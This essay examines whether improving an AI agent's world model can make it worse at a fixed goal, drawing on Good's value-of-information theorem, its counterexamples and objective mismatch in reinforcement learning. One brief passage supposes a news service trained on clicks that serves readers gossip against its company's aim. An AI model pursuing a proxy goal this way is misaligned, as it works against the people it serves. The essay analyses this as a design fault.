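# Does Improving an AI System's Beliefs About the World Make It Worse at Pursuing a Fixed Goal?

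## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Philosophers, decision theorists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have all asked how accurate beliefs relate to success in reaching a goal. Some writers claim that as a learning system becomes more accurate about the world, it becomes less effective at pursuing a fixed goal. The common assumption is the opposite, since someone who knows more can usually plan better. The claim appears in discussions of AI agents, in theories of how perception evolved, and in psychology, where hopeful illusions seem to help some people more than the facts do.

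A thought experiment about a hungry tourist gives the claim its simplest support. The tourist arrives in a large city with a map that marks restaurants and sights. A villain swaps the map for a long book that records who lives in every house but has nothing about food or attractions. The book contains far more accurate information about the city than the map did. Suppose there are 10,000 questions about the city, of which 9,900 concern residents' addresses and 100 concern places to eat and visit. The tourist could answer 1 per cent of them with the map and 99 per cent with the book, but is now worse at finding a meal because the book has no information about where to eat.

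### An agent with a world model

Many AI agents have a world model, which predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions, and a separate part that uses those predictions to choose actions. Engineers often train the world model only for accuracy, not for the agent's goal, because it is hard to trace how a change in the model affects the agent's success, and an agent that learned only from success would leave most of what it observes unused. This kind of training doesn't prevent the world model from becoming more accurate but less useful for achieving the goal.

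A few terms from machine learning make this more exact. A model is an adjustable formula that takes in data and puts out predictions. Its loss, or prediction error, is a score of how far those predictions fall from what happened, averaged over some set of cases, so that lower is better. Training changes the numbers inside the formula, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowers the loss. An agent also has a policy, the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions, and it receives a reward, a number that scores how well an action turned out. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of methods for training agents to make sequences of decisions, defines the agent's task as finding the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

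V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here, s is the state of the world at each step, a is the action the agent takes, R is the reward, and E is an average over the ways events could unfold, weighted by their probability. The formula does not include the loss, so better predictions raise the total only if they lead the agent to better actions.

### Epistemic and instrumental rationality

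The tourist's story separates what philosophers call epistemic and instrumental rationality. Epistemic rationality means holding accurate beliefs, ones that fit the evidence, and instrumental rationality means achieving one's aims. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, points out that people can judge a single belief by either standard. If an athlete has overwhelming evidence that she is unlikely to do well, it is epistemically rational for her to expect to do badly, even if that expectation foreseeably harms her performance.

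One reason to think the two kinds of rationality support each other is that people base their plans on their beliefs. Someone with a wrong map will find the shortest way across a city only by luck. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal counterpart for artificial agents, proving that any agent able to generalise across multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

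On the other hand, true beliefs are not guaranteed to be useful. *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs*, an essay on an internet forum about rationality, gives the example of film spoilers. Learning the ending in advance makes a viewer's beliefs more accurate, but many viewers would pay to avoid it because they enjoy the tension. The essay also mentions a student who has a thesis to write and knows where the best parties are. The knowledge is harmful in both cases, but for different reasons. The viewer wants an experience that requires not knowing the ending. The student is tempted by the parties, and a student immune to temptation could have the same knowledge without harm.

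Declining to learn something is also different from believing something false. Kelly describes a person who always believes exactly what the evidence supports, but chooses which questions to investigate based on which answers would be good to have. This person never breaks a rule of epistemic rationality, and neither does the filmgoer who avoids reviews. The filmgoer example therefore supports being selective about what to learn much better than it supports having false beliefs.

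Some people defend the reverse of the trade-off. The forum post *separating prediction from goal seeking* argues that when people let their wishes steer their forecasts, for instance by refusing to imagine futures they dread, they get worse at both predicting what will happen and getting what they want. The post offers this mainly as an observation about people, without rigorous support, but it does identify a mechanism: a person who never imagines a plan failing doesn't prepare for that failure.

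### What counts as improving a belief

"Improving an AI system's beliefs" can mean at least three things. The system can gain information, which means it learns something true and keeps everything it already knew. Its average prediction error can fall. Or it can become better calibrated, so that, for example, events to which it gives a 70 per cent chance happen closer to 70 per cent of the time.

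The tourist's swap counts as an improvement in beliefs only if improvement means lower average error. It is a case of exchanged information, in which someone gains some knowledge and loses other knowledge. If the villain had added the book without taking the map, the tourist would have gained information in the strict sense and could still have gone to lunch.

One can object that accuracy is only defined relative to a set of questions, and that the examiner in the story chose the wrong ones. The map would have scored higher if the exam had consisted of the questions the tourist was going to ask. This objection is correct, but the problem remains, because engineers have to measure loss on a set of cases fixed in advance, and they often do not know which questions the agent will need answered. A fall in average error shows only that the system has improved on that set of cases.

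Learning true information can also increase error. A commenter on *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs* imagines a city where half the people have black hair and half have blue. A visitor who happens to meet five blue-haired residents has learned five truths and may conclude that everyone there has blue hair. Another commenter replies that a careful visitor with no prior reason to expect a blue-haired city would start to suspect the sample instead. If so, the error depends on how the visitor draws inferences as well as on the facts learned.

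Calibration is the weakest of the three standards. Suppose half the mornings in a town are cloudy and half are clear, and it rains after 90 per cent of the cloudy ones and 50 per cent of the clear ones. A forecaster announces a 100 per cent chance of rain on cloudy mornings and 40 per cent on clear ones, so both figures are off by ten points. The forecaster then switches to announcing 70 per cent every day, which is perfectly calibrated because it rains on 70 per cent of all days. But the new forecast no longer distinguishes cloudy mornings from clear ones. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome, a common measure of loss, rises from 0.18 to 0.21, and a family that picnics only when the forecast chance of rain is below 50 per cent no longer picnics at all.

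### Whose goal, and worse in what sense

A fixed goal is a standard for ranking outcomes that does not change when beliefs change. It may be the goal the agent pursues or the goal its designer intended, and the same improvement in knowledge can help with one and hurt the other. Imagine a company that wants its news service to keep readers informed but trains it to maximise clicks. Clicks are a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants. With a better model of its readers, the service may get more clicks by showing them gossip. It would then be better at the goal it pursues but worse at the company's goal, and the fault would lie in the choice of clicks as the proxy.

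The phrase also assumes that an agent's goals are separate from its beliefs, which some theorists of the brain deny. According to predictive processing, the brain predicts its own sensory input and tries to reduce any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. *Controlled Optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020) argues that goals are therefore predictions that the brain holds with great confidence. For example, an animal keeps expecting adequate blood sugar during a famine, and this expectation drives it to look for food. The paper describes "an adaptively valuable trade-off between epistemic accuracy and optimistic prediction". It also describes a child who thinks she is brilliant at mathematics, discovers that she is not, and revises the expectation, so what had worked as a goal becomes an ordinary belief.

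If goals were predictions of this kind, part of the trade-off would follow almost by definition, because correcting the prediction would itself weaken the goal. It would also be hard to say what it means for the goal to stay fixed while beliefs improve. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) argues against merging beliefs with desires, because beliefs succeed when they fit the world and desires succeed when the world comes to fit them. A prediction firm enough to drive action has to discount the evidence against it, so it cannot also serve as a belief that responds to evidence. Yet people reaching for an object pursue the target while noticing and correcting errors in their hand's movement. The paper allows that some levels of the brain may not distinguish belief from desire. Its evidence counts against the idea that no level does, and that is enough for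 the question of a fixed goal to make sense.

"Worse" is also ambiguous. It can mean worse on average or worse on one unlucky occasion. Suppose an accurate traffic report tells a driver that a jam will add 30 minutes to her usual route. She takes a detour that adds 10 minutes, with a one in twenty chance that a fallen tree adds another 60. The detour adds an average of 13 minutes, so the report saves her 17 minutes on average. If a tree has fallen, she arrives 40 minutes later than she would have without the report, but that one delay doesn't show that traffic reports are bad for drivers.

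Decision theorists evaluate choices by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from learning something before choosing. If a traffic report saves a driver an average of 17 minutes on the one day in ten when there is a jam, and changes nothing on other days, its value is 1.7 minutes a day. Stories of knowledge that backfired often describe an unlucky result of a choice that had the higher expected utility.

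### Necessarily, usually, sometimes

The claim that better beliefs make an agent worse at pursuing its goal could mean that they necessarily do, usually do, or sometimes do. The first version is the strongest and the easiest to test, because a single case of better beliefs helping refutes it, such as a tourist using a map to find lunch.

Showing that better beliefs usually do harm requires specifying which agents, goals and improvements are included, and how much weight each gets. A dispute about the evolution of perception shows how much depends on those choices. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) proves, in a formal model, that a strategy of seeking the highest expected payoff does consistently better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. For example, if too little salt and too much salt are equally harmful to an animal, and its senses can send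 only two signals, it will learn more about its prospects from signals for "harmful" and "fine" than from signals for "less salt" and "more salt".

But if the animal has a further task, such as deciding whether to seek salt or avoid it, the signal "harmful" no longer suffices, because it covers both too little salt and too much. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva proves a general result for creatures that must use one fixed way of perceiving across many tasks. Whenever such a creature cannot tell two states of the world apart, its expected error grows with the average squared difference between the values those states have across its tasks. Selection therefore favours senses that preserve the distinctions the tasks require, as far as capacity allows, and it can merge the rest without increasing the error. Distorted perception can win when there is a single task, but accuracy about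 whatever matters to the tasks wins when there are many. The two theorems are compatible, and which of them describes the usual case depends on how many different things a typical creature has to do.

One genuine example is enough to show that better beliefs sometimes do harm, but it establishes nothing stronger. It is hard to be sure that the beliefs caused the harm. In a language model, as Murphy notes, the policy and the world model are the same model, so training meant to improve its predictions can also change its behaviour directly. The same problem can make better beliefs look more helpful than they are. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained to predict deliberately mismatched observations predicted less accurately than agents trained on the true ones, but still kept substantial gains on their tasks. Comparing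 success before and after training therefore cannot separate the effect of the knowledge from the other effects of the training.

The tourist's story avoids this confusion because the tourist's appetite and reasoning ability are the same before and after the theft. It shows that replacing some of an agent's information with other information can leave the agent worse off even as its average error falls. It doesn't show this for information added to what the agent already has. In that case, a theorem in decision theory shows that, under certain conditions, an ideal agent never expects to be worse off for learning something true if it gives up nothing to learn it.

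## Can free, true information make an ideal agent do worse?

Philosophers usually credit this theorem to the British statistician I. J. Good, who published a short proof in 1967. As Ahmed and Salow recall in *Don't Look Now*, the philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why people who can already assign probabilities on their evidence should bother to make new observations. Good answered that observations improve decisions on average when they are nearly free.

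Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, points out that in 1931 the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had already proved a more general result than Good's theorem. She showed that if two sources of information cost the same, and one reveals everything the other does and more, a decision-maker should never expect to do worse with the more informative source. Good's theorem is the special case in which the less informative source reveals nothing.

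### The proof

Suppose a gambler can take or refuse a bet that is equally likely to win or lose $1. Her expected gain is 0 either way. Before deciding, she can listen for free to a tipster, who is equally likely to say "win" or "lose". The bet has a 0.8 chance of winning after he says "win" and a 0.2 chance after he says "lose". If he says "win", she takes the bet and expects to gain 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60. If he says "lose", she refuses and gains nothing. Listening therefore raises her expected gain from 0 to 0.5 × $0.60 + 0.5 × $0 = $0.30.

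The general proof has the same shape. Let a stand for an option, e for an answer the agent might learn, P(e) for the probability of that answer, and V(a | e) for the expected utility of option a once the agent has learned e. Then the two ways of deciding have these values:

Choosing now: max_a Σ_e P(e) V(a | e)

Choosing after learning: Σ_e P(e) max_a V(a | e)

An agent that chooses now has to pick one option for all the answers, so it gets the maximum of an average. An agent that learns first can pick a different option for each answer, so it gets an average of maxima. Call the best option without the information a*. After any answer e, a* is still available, so the best option at that point is at least as good as a*:

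max_a V(a | e) ≥ V(a* | e)

Multiplying both sides by P(e) and adding up over all the answers turns the left side into the value of learning first and the right side into the value of choosing now. An average of maxima is therefore never below the maximum of the average, and it is higher if there is any chance of an answer that would remove a* from the best options. In the gambler's case, betting without the tip has an expected gain of $0.60 half the time and an expected loss of $0.60 the other half, and listening to the tip replaces that loss with zero.

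Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can set one tax regime for the whole country or a separate one for each state. If it gives each state the regime that produces the most income there, no state's income is lower than under the single regime, so the total can't be lower. Leonard Savage, who developed the version of decision theory that Good used, thought the result almost obvious because, as Wheeler quotes him in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, "the person is free to ignore the observation."

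As with the driver's traffic report, the tip helps only on average. On one day in ten the tipster says "win" and the bet loses, leaving the gambler a dollar poorer than if she had refused the tip.

The average also depends on the probabilities the agent held before learning. Suppose the gambler is wrong about the tipster, and the bet in fact wins only 20 per cent of the time after he says "win". She will then lose an average of 30 cents by listening, although she expected to gain 30. Good's theorem shows that listening was reasonable given what she believed about the tipster, but it doesn't rule out a loss if those beliefs were wrong.

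### What the proof assumes

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Learning costs nothing in money, time or missed opportunities.
- Learning leaves the options, their payoffs and other agents' behaviour unchanged.
- The agent is certain that it will process the information correctly. In decision theory this means conditionalisation: after learning an answer, the agent gives any claim the probability it previously gave that claim on the supposition that the answer was true.
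- The agent learns one of a set of mutually exclusive answers, exactly one of which is true.
- The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, both before and after learning.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents Paul Graves's proof that the theorem also covers observations that make a claim more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse in poor light. Pettigrew shows that the theorem still holds when the agent is uncertain which decision it will face, provided it takes account of what it learns from facing one decision rather than another.

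The assumption that information is free is stricter than it seems. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can always put off its decision a little longer. If it always looked before acting, it would never act, and it would miss out on everything it could have gained by choosing, even though each look was free.

### Learning that changes the payoffs

Skyrms describes a scene from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, Abbott asks if he's sure the match is dry. Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to check. The test gave him accurate information but used up the match.

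Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a less obvious case, similar to the film spoilers. Someone prefers a crime novel to a biography because she likes suspense, but she would prefer the biography if she had first read a plot summary that named the villain. It is rational for her to choose without reading the summary, even though it is free and accurate.

The natural explanation is that the summary lowers the payoff of reading the novel, so the case breaks the assumption that payoffs stay the same. Schwarz points out that this assumption has to cover the effects of knowing the answer as well. The reader's enjoyment doesn't depend on who the villain is, only on whether she knows. If the assumption were only that payoffs don't depend on the answer, the novel would satisfy it and the theorem would still fail.

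Schwarz also argues that realistic evidence never fits Good's model exactly, because people who learn something usually also learn that they now know it. Each thing the reader might learn then includes the fact that she has seen the summary. If she doesn't read it, none of these things is true, so together they don't cover every possibility, which leaves a real gap in the proof. In practice, the gap matters only when something the agent cares about depends on whether the agent knows, as suspense does. Most decisions about whether to carry an umbrella don't involve anything of that kind.

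### Predictors, threats and rivals

Learning can also affect how other agents behave. In another of Schwarz's cases, a man must take either a black box or a white box, and he may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already put $1 in the black box if she predicted that he would look, or $2 in the white box if she predicted that he wouldn't, and left the other box empty. He thinks the two predictions equally likely. If he doesn't look, he takes the white box, which is worth an average of $1 to him. If he looks, he becomes confident that the predictor foresaw it, so he takes the black box, which by his original estimate is worth only 50 cents.

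The weather is irrelevant to this result. The predictor rewards people for not looking, and she would do so whatever was outside the window.

These figures assume causal decision theory, which values an act only for what it causes. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for. It gives the same advice here, since people who look can expect to find $1 and people who don't can expect to find $2. The two theories give different advice in Newcomb's problem, where a person can take either a closed box alone or the closed box together with a visible $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

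Skyrms adds an offer to peek into the closed box before choosing, which the predictor has taken into account. An evidential decision theorist would refuse to peek. She would reason that, whatever she saw, she would then take the $1,000 as well, which would be a sign that the closed box was empty. Good's theorem therefore fails for evidential decision theory. Skyrms argues that it holds for causal decision theory, as long as the observation reveals facts about the world without changing them.

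Schwarz has a counterexample to that as well. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a man would take if he had no evidence in favour of either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw her do it offers the man a note about which box has the money, and he thinks the note is 90 per cent likely to be right. If he chooses without reading it, he can expect to get the dollar. If he reads it, he will follow it, and his expected payoff drops to 90 cents. Reading the note makes him do worse because the psychologist placed the money to match his uninformed choice, which is therefore more reliable than the note.

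Threats can make knowledge harmful without raising any question about which decision theory is right. Suppose an extortionist wants to open a vault, can tell who knows the password, and threatens only those people. Anyone who wants the vault to stay shut is safer without the password. But another extortionist could just as easily hurt people for not knowing it. One can invent a punishment for any state of mind, so such cases are no reason to expect knowledge to be harmful in general.

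A more ordinary problem is that rivals react to what someone knows. Wheeler recounts the economist George Akerlof's analysis of the used-car market. A dealer knows which of his cars are bad, and his customers know that he knows. They may not buy at all, for fear of paying a good car's price for a bad one. One way to restore the market would be to make the dealer as ignorant as his customers.

Wheeler also works through a game from a textbook by Martin Osborne. Two players choose at the same time, and there are two equally likely states of the world. The table gives the payoffs in the first state for one version of the game, with the first player's payoff listed first.

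| | Second player: Left | Second player: Middle | Second player: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: Top | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.2 |
| First player: Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the second state, the Middle and Right columns change places. If neither player knows the state, the second player does best with Left whatever her opponent does, because Middle and Right each give her a high payoff in only one state. Her opponent works this out and chooses Bottom, so they both get 2.

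If the second player learns the state and her opponent knows she has, she will choose Right in the first state and Middle in the second, because in each state that choice pays her more than Left, whatever he does. He would get nothing from Bottom, so he chooses Top, and her payoff falls from 2 to 1.2. Other versions of the game raise her payoff after learning the state to at most 1.5.

She is worse off because her opponent knows that she is informed. If she learned the state in secret, he would still choose Bottom, and she would get 3, which is more than she gets when uninformed.

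### Mistakes in using the evidence

Information can hurt a person who decides alone, contrary to Osborne's view that it can hurt only in games because a lone decision-maker can ignore what she learns. She may fail to ignore it, or may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who believes that his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him conclude the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has good reason to avoid the experiment.

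In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth shows that a modest doubt about one's own reasoning can have the same effect. Ann is offered a bet on the second of two tosses of a coin that may be biased in either direction. She can refuse, make a small bet that wins or loses $1, or make a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. She can watch the first toss before she chooses. If it lands heads, she should conclude that the second toss has a two-thirds chance of landing heads. The small bet on heads then has an expected gain of about 33 cents, and the reckless one an expected loss of $2.

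Ann suspects, however, that she may overreact to the first toss, become far too sure that the second will match it, and make the reckless bet. If ε is her probability of doing this, then watching the toss is worth

⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε

to her. This is less than zero when ε is above 1/7. In that case she should look away, even if she would in fact have reasoned perfectly.

Neth also proves more generally that if an agent thinks there is any chance it will process information incorrectly, there is some decision for which it should refuse free information, provided that its errors don't tend to favor the better option by luck. Neth notes that AI agents can malfunction, as people can. Similar reasoning may explain why some people refuse medical tests, or avoid learning something to guard against their own later weakness.

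Neth shows that free information can do harm in some decision, but it may still be useful in most. If Ann puts her chance of overreacting at 5 per cent, watching the toss is worth about 22 cents to her. When watching hurts her, the cause is what she infers from the first toss. Her belief about how it landed is true, and would have been worth 33 cents to someone who used it well.

An agent can also go wrong by taking a true report at face value. Pettigrew imagines a man whose handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. When a woman asks about its colour, he says "rose or teal" if it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. She can then accept a gamble that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 if it isn't. Before asking, she would refuse, because the gamble has an expected loss of one third. After either answer, if she considers only its content, she thinks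 teal has a 50 per cent chance and accepts. She therefore loses an average of one third by asking, even though the man's answers are always true.

A listener who knows how the man picks his answers does much better. When he says "teal or ochre", she can tell that the handkerchief is ochre, so she refuses the gamble. When he says "rose or teal", she accepts. She gains one third on average from the same answers that make the other listener lose one third on average.

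### The unmarked clock

That solution works only if the listener knows exactly which answer she heard. Ahmed and Salow use an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson to argue that an agent may not know exactly what it has learned. A clock has no numbers and a single hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, labeled here as 0 to 59. Someone who glances at the clock can tell where the hand is to within one position. If it is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

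She can buy two bets at 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even number. Without looking, she thinks each bet has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so she expects to lose 10 cents on either one and buys neither. Suppose she looks when the hand is at 53. Two of the three positions she can't rule out are even, so she now gives "even" a two-thirds chance and expects to gain almost 7 cents by betting on it. She buys that bet and loses her 60 cents, because 53 is odd.

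The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because odd and even numbers alternate. She can work out beforehand that looking will cost her 60 cents, even though everything she would learn is true.

She can't work out the hand's position by reasoning about her own evidence, because she doesn't know exactly what that evidence is. If she knew it was exactly "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand is at 53, since any other position would have given her different evidence. But a quick glance isn't that precise. For all she can tell, the hand is at 52 and her evidence is "51, 52 or 53". Good's proof doesn't apply here because it requires the things she might learn to be mutually exclusive, and what she might learn from one position overlaps with what she might learn from the next.

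Some philosophers deny this description and hold that people can always tell what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that they don't need to settle the matter, because "Look before you leap, if looking is free" was supposed to be a truism, and a truism can't depend on a disputed theory of perception.

Another objection is that someone who glances at a clock is normally most confident in the middle of the range. If she gives 53 an 80 per cent chance and its neighbours 10 per cent each, she will bet on "odd" and win, so she should look. Ahmed and Salow calculate that, with suitable prices for the bets, the problem arises whenever she gives each neighbour more than a 25 per cent chance. They argue that eyesight could work this way. For example, a person who guessed the position many times might be right one time in three and never be out by more than one.

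The example also works only if the bets match the blur in her vision. Pettigrew observes that if the bets were about which half of the dial the hand was in, the same kind of glance would be worth having. He also reports that the economist John Geanakoplos showed free information is never harmful in expectation under weaker conditions than Good's. The possible lessons may overlap, as long as one of any overlapping pair contains the other, everything the agent learns is true, and the agent also learns that its evidence supports what it learned. Overlapping lessons are therefore not always harmful, though the clock example breaks these weaker conditions too.

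### Imprecise probabilities and risk aversion

An agent that perceives and reasons perfectly can still refuse free information if it doesn't choose by ordinary expected utility. Some theorists think an agent with very little evidence about an event should have a range of probabilities for it. Wheeler, for example, gives Germany between a 10 and a 90 per cent chance of winning the next football World Cup, and won't be more exact.

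We can now add a fair coin toss. One option is a bet that wins €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise, it loses €1. The only other option is to pay 50 cents not to bet. Because the coin is fair, the chance of winning the bet is 50 per cent whatever Germany's chances are. The bet therefore has an expected value of zero, which is better than losing 50 cents.

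Suppose the agent sees the coin before choosing. If it landed heads, the results match only if Germany wins, which has a 10 to 90 per cent chance. If it landed tails, they match only if Germany doesn't win, which has the same range. Statisticians call this change from a precise probability to an imprecise one dilation. An agent that compares options by their worst expected value within the range now values the bet at a loss of 80 cents, so it pays 50 cents to avoid it. It will do this however the coin lands, so it would rather not see the coin.

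Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016), show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules. They prefer rules that permit avoiding free evidence over rules that require avoiding it.

Aversion to risk can have a similar effect. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, gives an example with two lotteries:

| | State 1 (probability 1/6) | State 2 (probability 1/3) | State 3 (probability 1/2) |
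|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

The agent follows a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. It scores a lottery by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by less than its probability. In this example the weight is the square of the probability. Lottery A scores 0 + (1/2)² + (1/6)², or about 0.28, and Lottery B scores −1 + (5/6)² + 4 × (1/3)², or about 0.14, so the agent chooses A.

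Suppose the agent can find out whether state 3 holds before choosing. If it does, both lotteries pay nothing. If it doesn't, the probabilities of states 1 and 2 rise to 1/3 and 2/3. Lottery A then scores about 1.11 and lottery B about 1.22, so the agent switches to B. Finding out first therefore gives the agent B's payoffs in every state. It currently prefers A's payoffs to B's, so it prefers not to find out.

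In the tax comparison, a government that also cares about equality across the country may leave larger gaps between states than it wants if it chooses the best regime for each state separately. Similarly, the risk-averse agent cares about the spread of its payoffs across all possible answers, and it loses control of that spread if it decides separately after each answer.

Whether the information makes this agent "do worse" depends on the standard. Lottery A pays about 0.67 on average and lottery B about 1.17, so an agent that looked at the information first would collect more over many repetitions. It does worse only by its own standard, because it is willing to accept a lower average for more safety.

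Some decision theorists see refusing free information as a sign that such rules are irrational. Neth answers that an agent like Ann, who does maximise expected utility, will sometimes refuse it too, so the objection is much weaker.

### Replies to the counterexamples

Defenders of Good's theorem usually argue that the apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. This reply works for the match, the crime novel and the password, and for Osborne's game if the cost includes the opponent's reaction. But if "cost" meant anything that makes learning turn out badly, the theorem would be true by definition and would not help anyone decide when to look. Ye avoids this by calling information free if neither looking nor the result changes the utility of any outcome. By that definition, the glance at the clock is free, since the two bets cost and pay the same before and after it. The coin toss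 and the question about state 3 are also free.

In a related reply, a commenter on Schwarz's post suggests treating the novel with suspense and the novel without it as two different acts. The summary then replaces one option with a worse one, and Good's theorem only compares choices from the same set of options. This defends the theorem but narrows the advice that follows from it. Before looking at the summary, the novel's reader has to ask whether she will still have the same options afterwards. The reply doesn't help with the clock example, where the options never change.

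Ahmed and Salow accept that the theorem can fail and offer a weaker principle, which they call Conditionality. Under this principle, an agent should make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so for free. The agent need not learn the answer. For example, someone betting on a coin could program a computer to bet on heads if the coin is made of one metal and on tails if it is made of another. She could also program it to make the same bet in both cases. Every option she had before is therefore still available, and adding options to a set never makes its best option worse.

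Conditionality still holds in the unmarked clock case. A machine that read the hand's exact position and bought the matching bet would earn 40 cents every time. A person who glances at the clock and then does what seems best also makes her bet depend on the position, but in the worst possible way. Conditionality also holds for a risk-averse agent, because the agent picks its whole plan in advance and can take the overall spread of payoffs into account.

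Ye uses a similar idea to defend the value of learning itself. More informative evidence makes more plans available. Someone with a weather forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time can imitate one that is right 80 per cent of the time by going against it on one occasion in eight, but the reverse is impossible. More evidence is therefore never worse, provided that the agent is certain to follow the available plan that looked best beforehand. Someone who resolved to buy neither bet and kept to it could look at the clock without losing anything. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent would keep to such a plan once its preferences had changed. Savage's remark that a person can ignore an observation is true of agents that keep to their plans, but other agents may be unable to ignore what they have learned.

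### What the theorem implies for a general trade-off

Good's inequality holds whatever values the agent assigns to outcomes, so an agent that satisfies the assumptions should never expect free information to make it worse at pursuing a fixed goal, however strange the goal. The theorem also helps diagnose real cases. If added information makes a system do worse on average by its own goal, the system has broken one of the assumptions or started with wrong probabilities, and finding out which will explain the harm.

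Neither the theorem nor the counterexamples settle whether information usually helps or hurts real systems. No real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions perfectly. Many of the counterexamples need a special arrangement, such as a predictor who dislikes curiosity or a bet on odd and even numbers, and a small change would make the same information useful. Competition with rivals and errors of reasoning are much more common, so they are more serious reasons to doubt that information always helps.

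The theorem also measures outcomes against the goal of the agent that learns and chooses. Neth mentions a later paper in which Good observed that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should learn more before choosing. An AI system's designer is in that position, and may not benefit from informing a system whose goals or probabilities differ from the designer's.

Finally, the theorem doesn't cover cases where an agent gains some information but loses other information, as when the tourist has a book of addresses in place of a map. The proof assumes that the best option without the new information is still available afterwards, and that the agent still knows what made it good.

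## Why a model that predicts better overall can guide action worse

An example with nine yes-or-no facts shows the harm such an exchange can do. A driver can go home by either of two roads, one of which is under water. One fact determines which road is flooded, and the other eight are whether each of eight shops is open. The facts are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no.

We can measure a model's error on a fact as −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives the truth. A model that gives the truth a probability of 1 has an error of 0. A model with no information about a yes-or-no fact gives the truth a probability of 1/2, so its error is 1 bit.

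| What the model knows | Error left | Chance of picking the open road |
|---|---|---|
| The eight shops | 1 bit | 50% |
| The road | 8 bits | 100% |
| The eight shops and the road | 0 bits | 100% |

The model with information about the shops has an eighth of the error of the model with information about the road, but a driver who follows it ends up in the water half the time. Adding the road to the model fixes this without removing any shops. As with the tourist's book, the information about the shops does harm only if the model has limited capacity and storing the shops leaves no room for the road.

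Limited capacity alone doesn't make lower error harmful on average. Suppose a model can store k of the nine facts, and training selects them at random. The fact about the road is stored with probability k/9. If it isn't stored, the model picks a road at random, so its overall probability of picking the right road is 1/2 + k/18. Each extra fact removes 1 bit of error and makes the right choice about 5.6 percentage points more likely.

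Real training doesn't pick facts at random, and a fact that matters a lot may contribute little to the average error. Suppose the driver's usual road floods one day in ten. A model that always predicts a 10 per cent chance of flooding has an average error of 0.47 bits on that fact, compared with 1 bit for each shop it knows nothing about. If it has room for eight facts, it gets the lowest error by learning the eight shops and leaving out the road, but it then sends the driver into a flood one day in ten.

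### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent plans with a world model it has learned, training and planning have different objectives:

Training: max_θ Σ_i log p_θ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)

Control: max over a_t, …, a_{t+T} of E[r(s_t, a_t) + … + r(s_{t+T}, a_{t+T})]

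θ stands for the numbers inside the model, and s, a and s′ are a recorded situation, the action the agent took and the situation that followed. Training raises the probability the model gives to what happened. The sum in the training line is the log-likelihood, which rises as prediction error falls. The control line uses the trained model to look for the actions with the highest expected reward r. Because r is missing from the training line, training treats a mistake about the shops the same as a mistake about the road.

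Lambert and colleagues trace this method to an older engineering practice called system identification. Engineers collected data from the whole range of situations a machine could be in, fitted a model, and used it for whatever task they had. This works if the data are practically unlimited and cover that whole range. A learning agent has much less data, and most of it comes from the situations it encountered while pursuing its goal.

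The researchers trained 1,000 models for cart-pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, in which a simulated two-legged runner has to run fast. They compared the reward an agent earned using each model with the likelihood the model assigned to three sets of data, a measure of its predictive accuracy. On recordings of expert performance, agents with more accurate models tended to earn more reward. The trend was weaker on data that covered more of the possible situations, and there was no clear trend on data spread over all of them.

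These results are better evidence about where to measure accuracy than about whether it helps. Accuracy in the situations a skilled agent meets was correlated with reward. Accuracy across all situations was a poor guide to reward, but the results don't show that models with higher overall accuracy generally did worse.

Another result from the same experiments is closer to the tourist's swap, because ordinary training exchanged useful accuracy for accuracy elsewhere. When the researchers trained cart-pole models on data from the whole range of situations, the reward peaked and then fell, even though the error on new data from that range was still slowly decreasing. Before the reward fell, the models had started to get worse at predicting the situations a working controller encounters.

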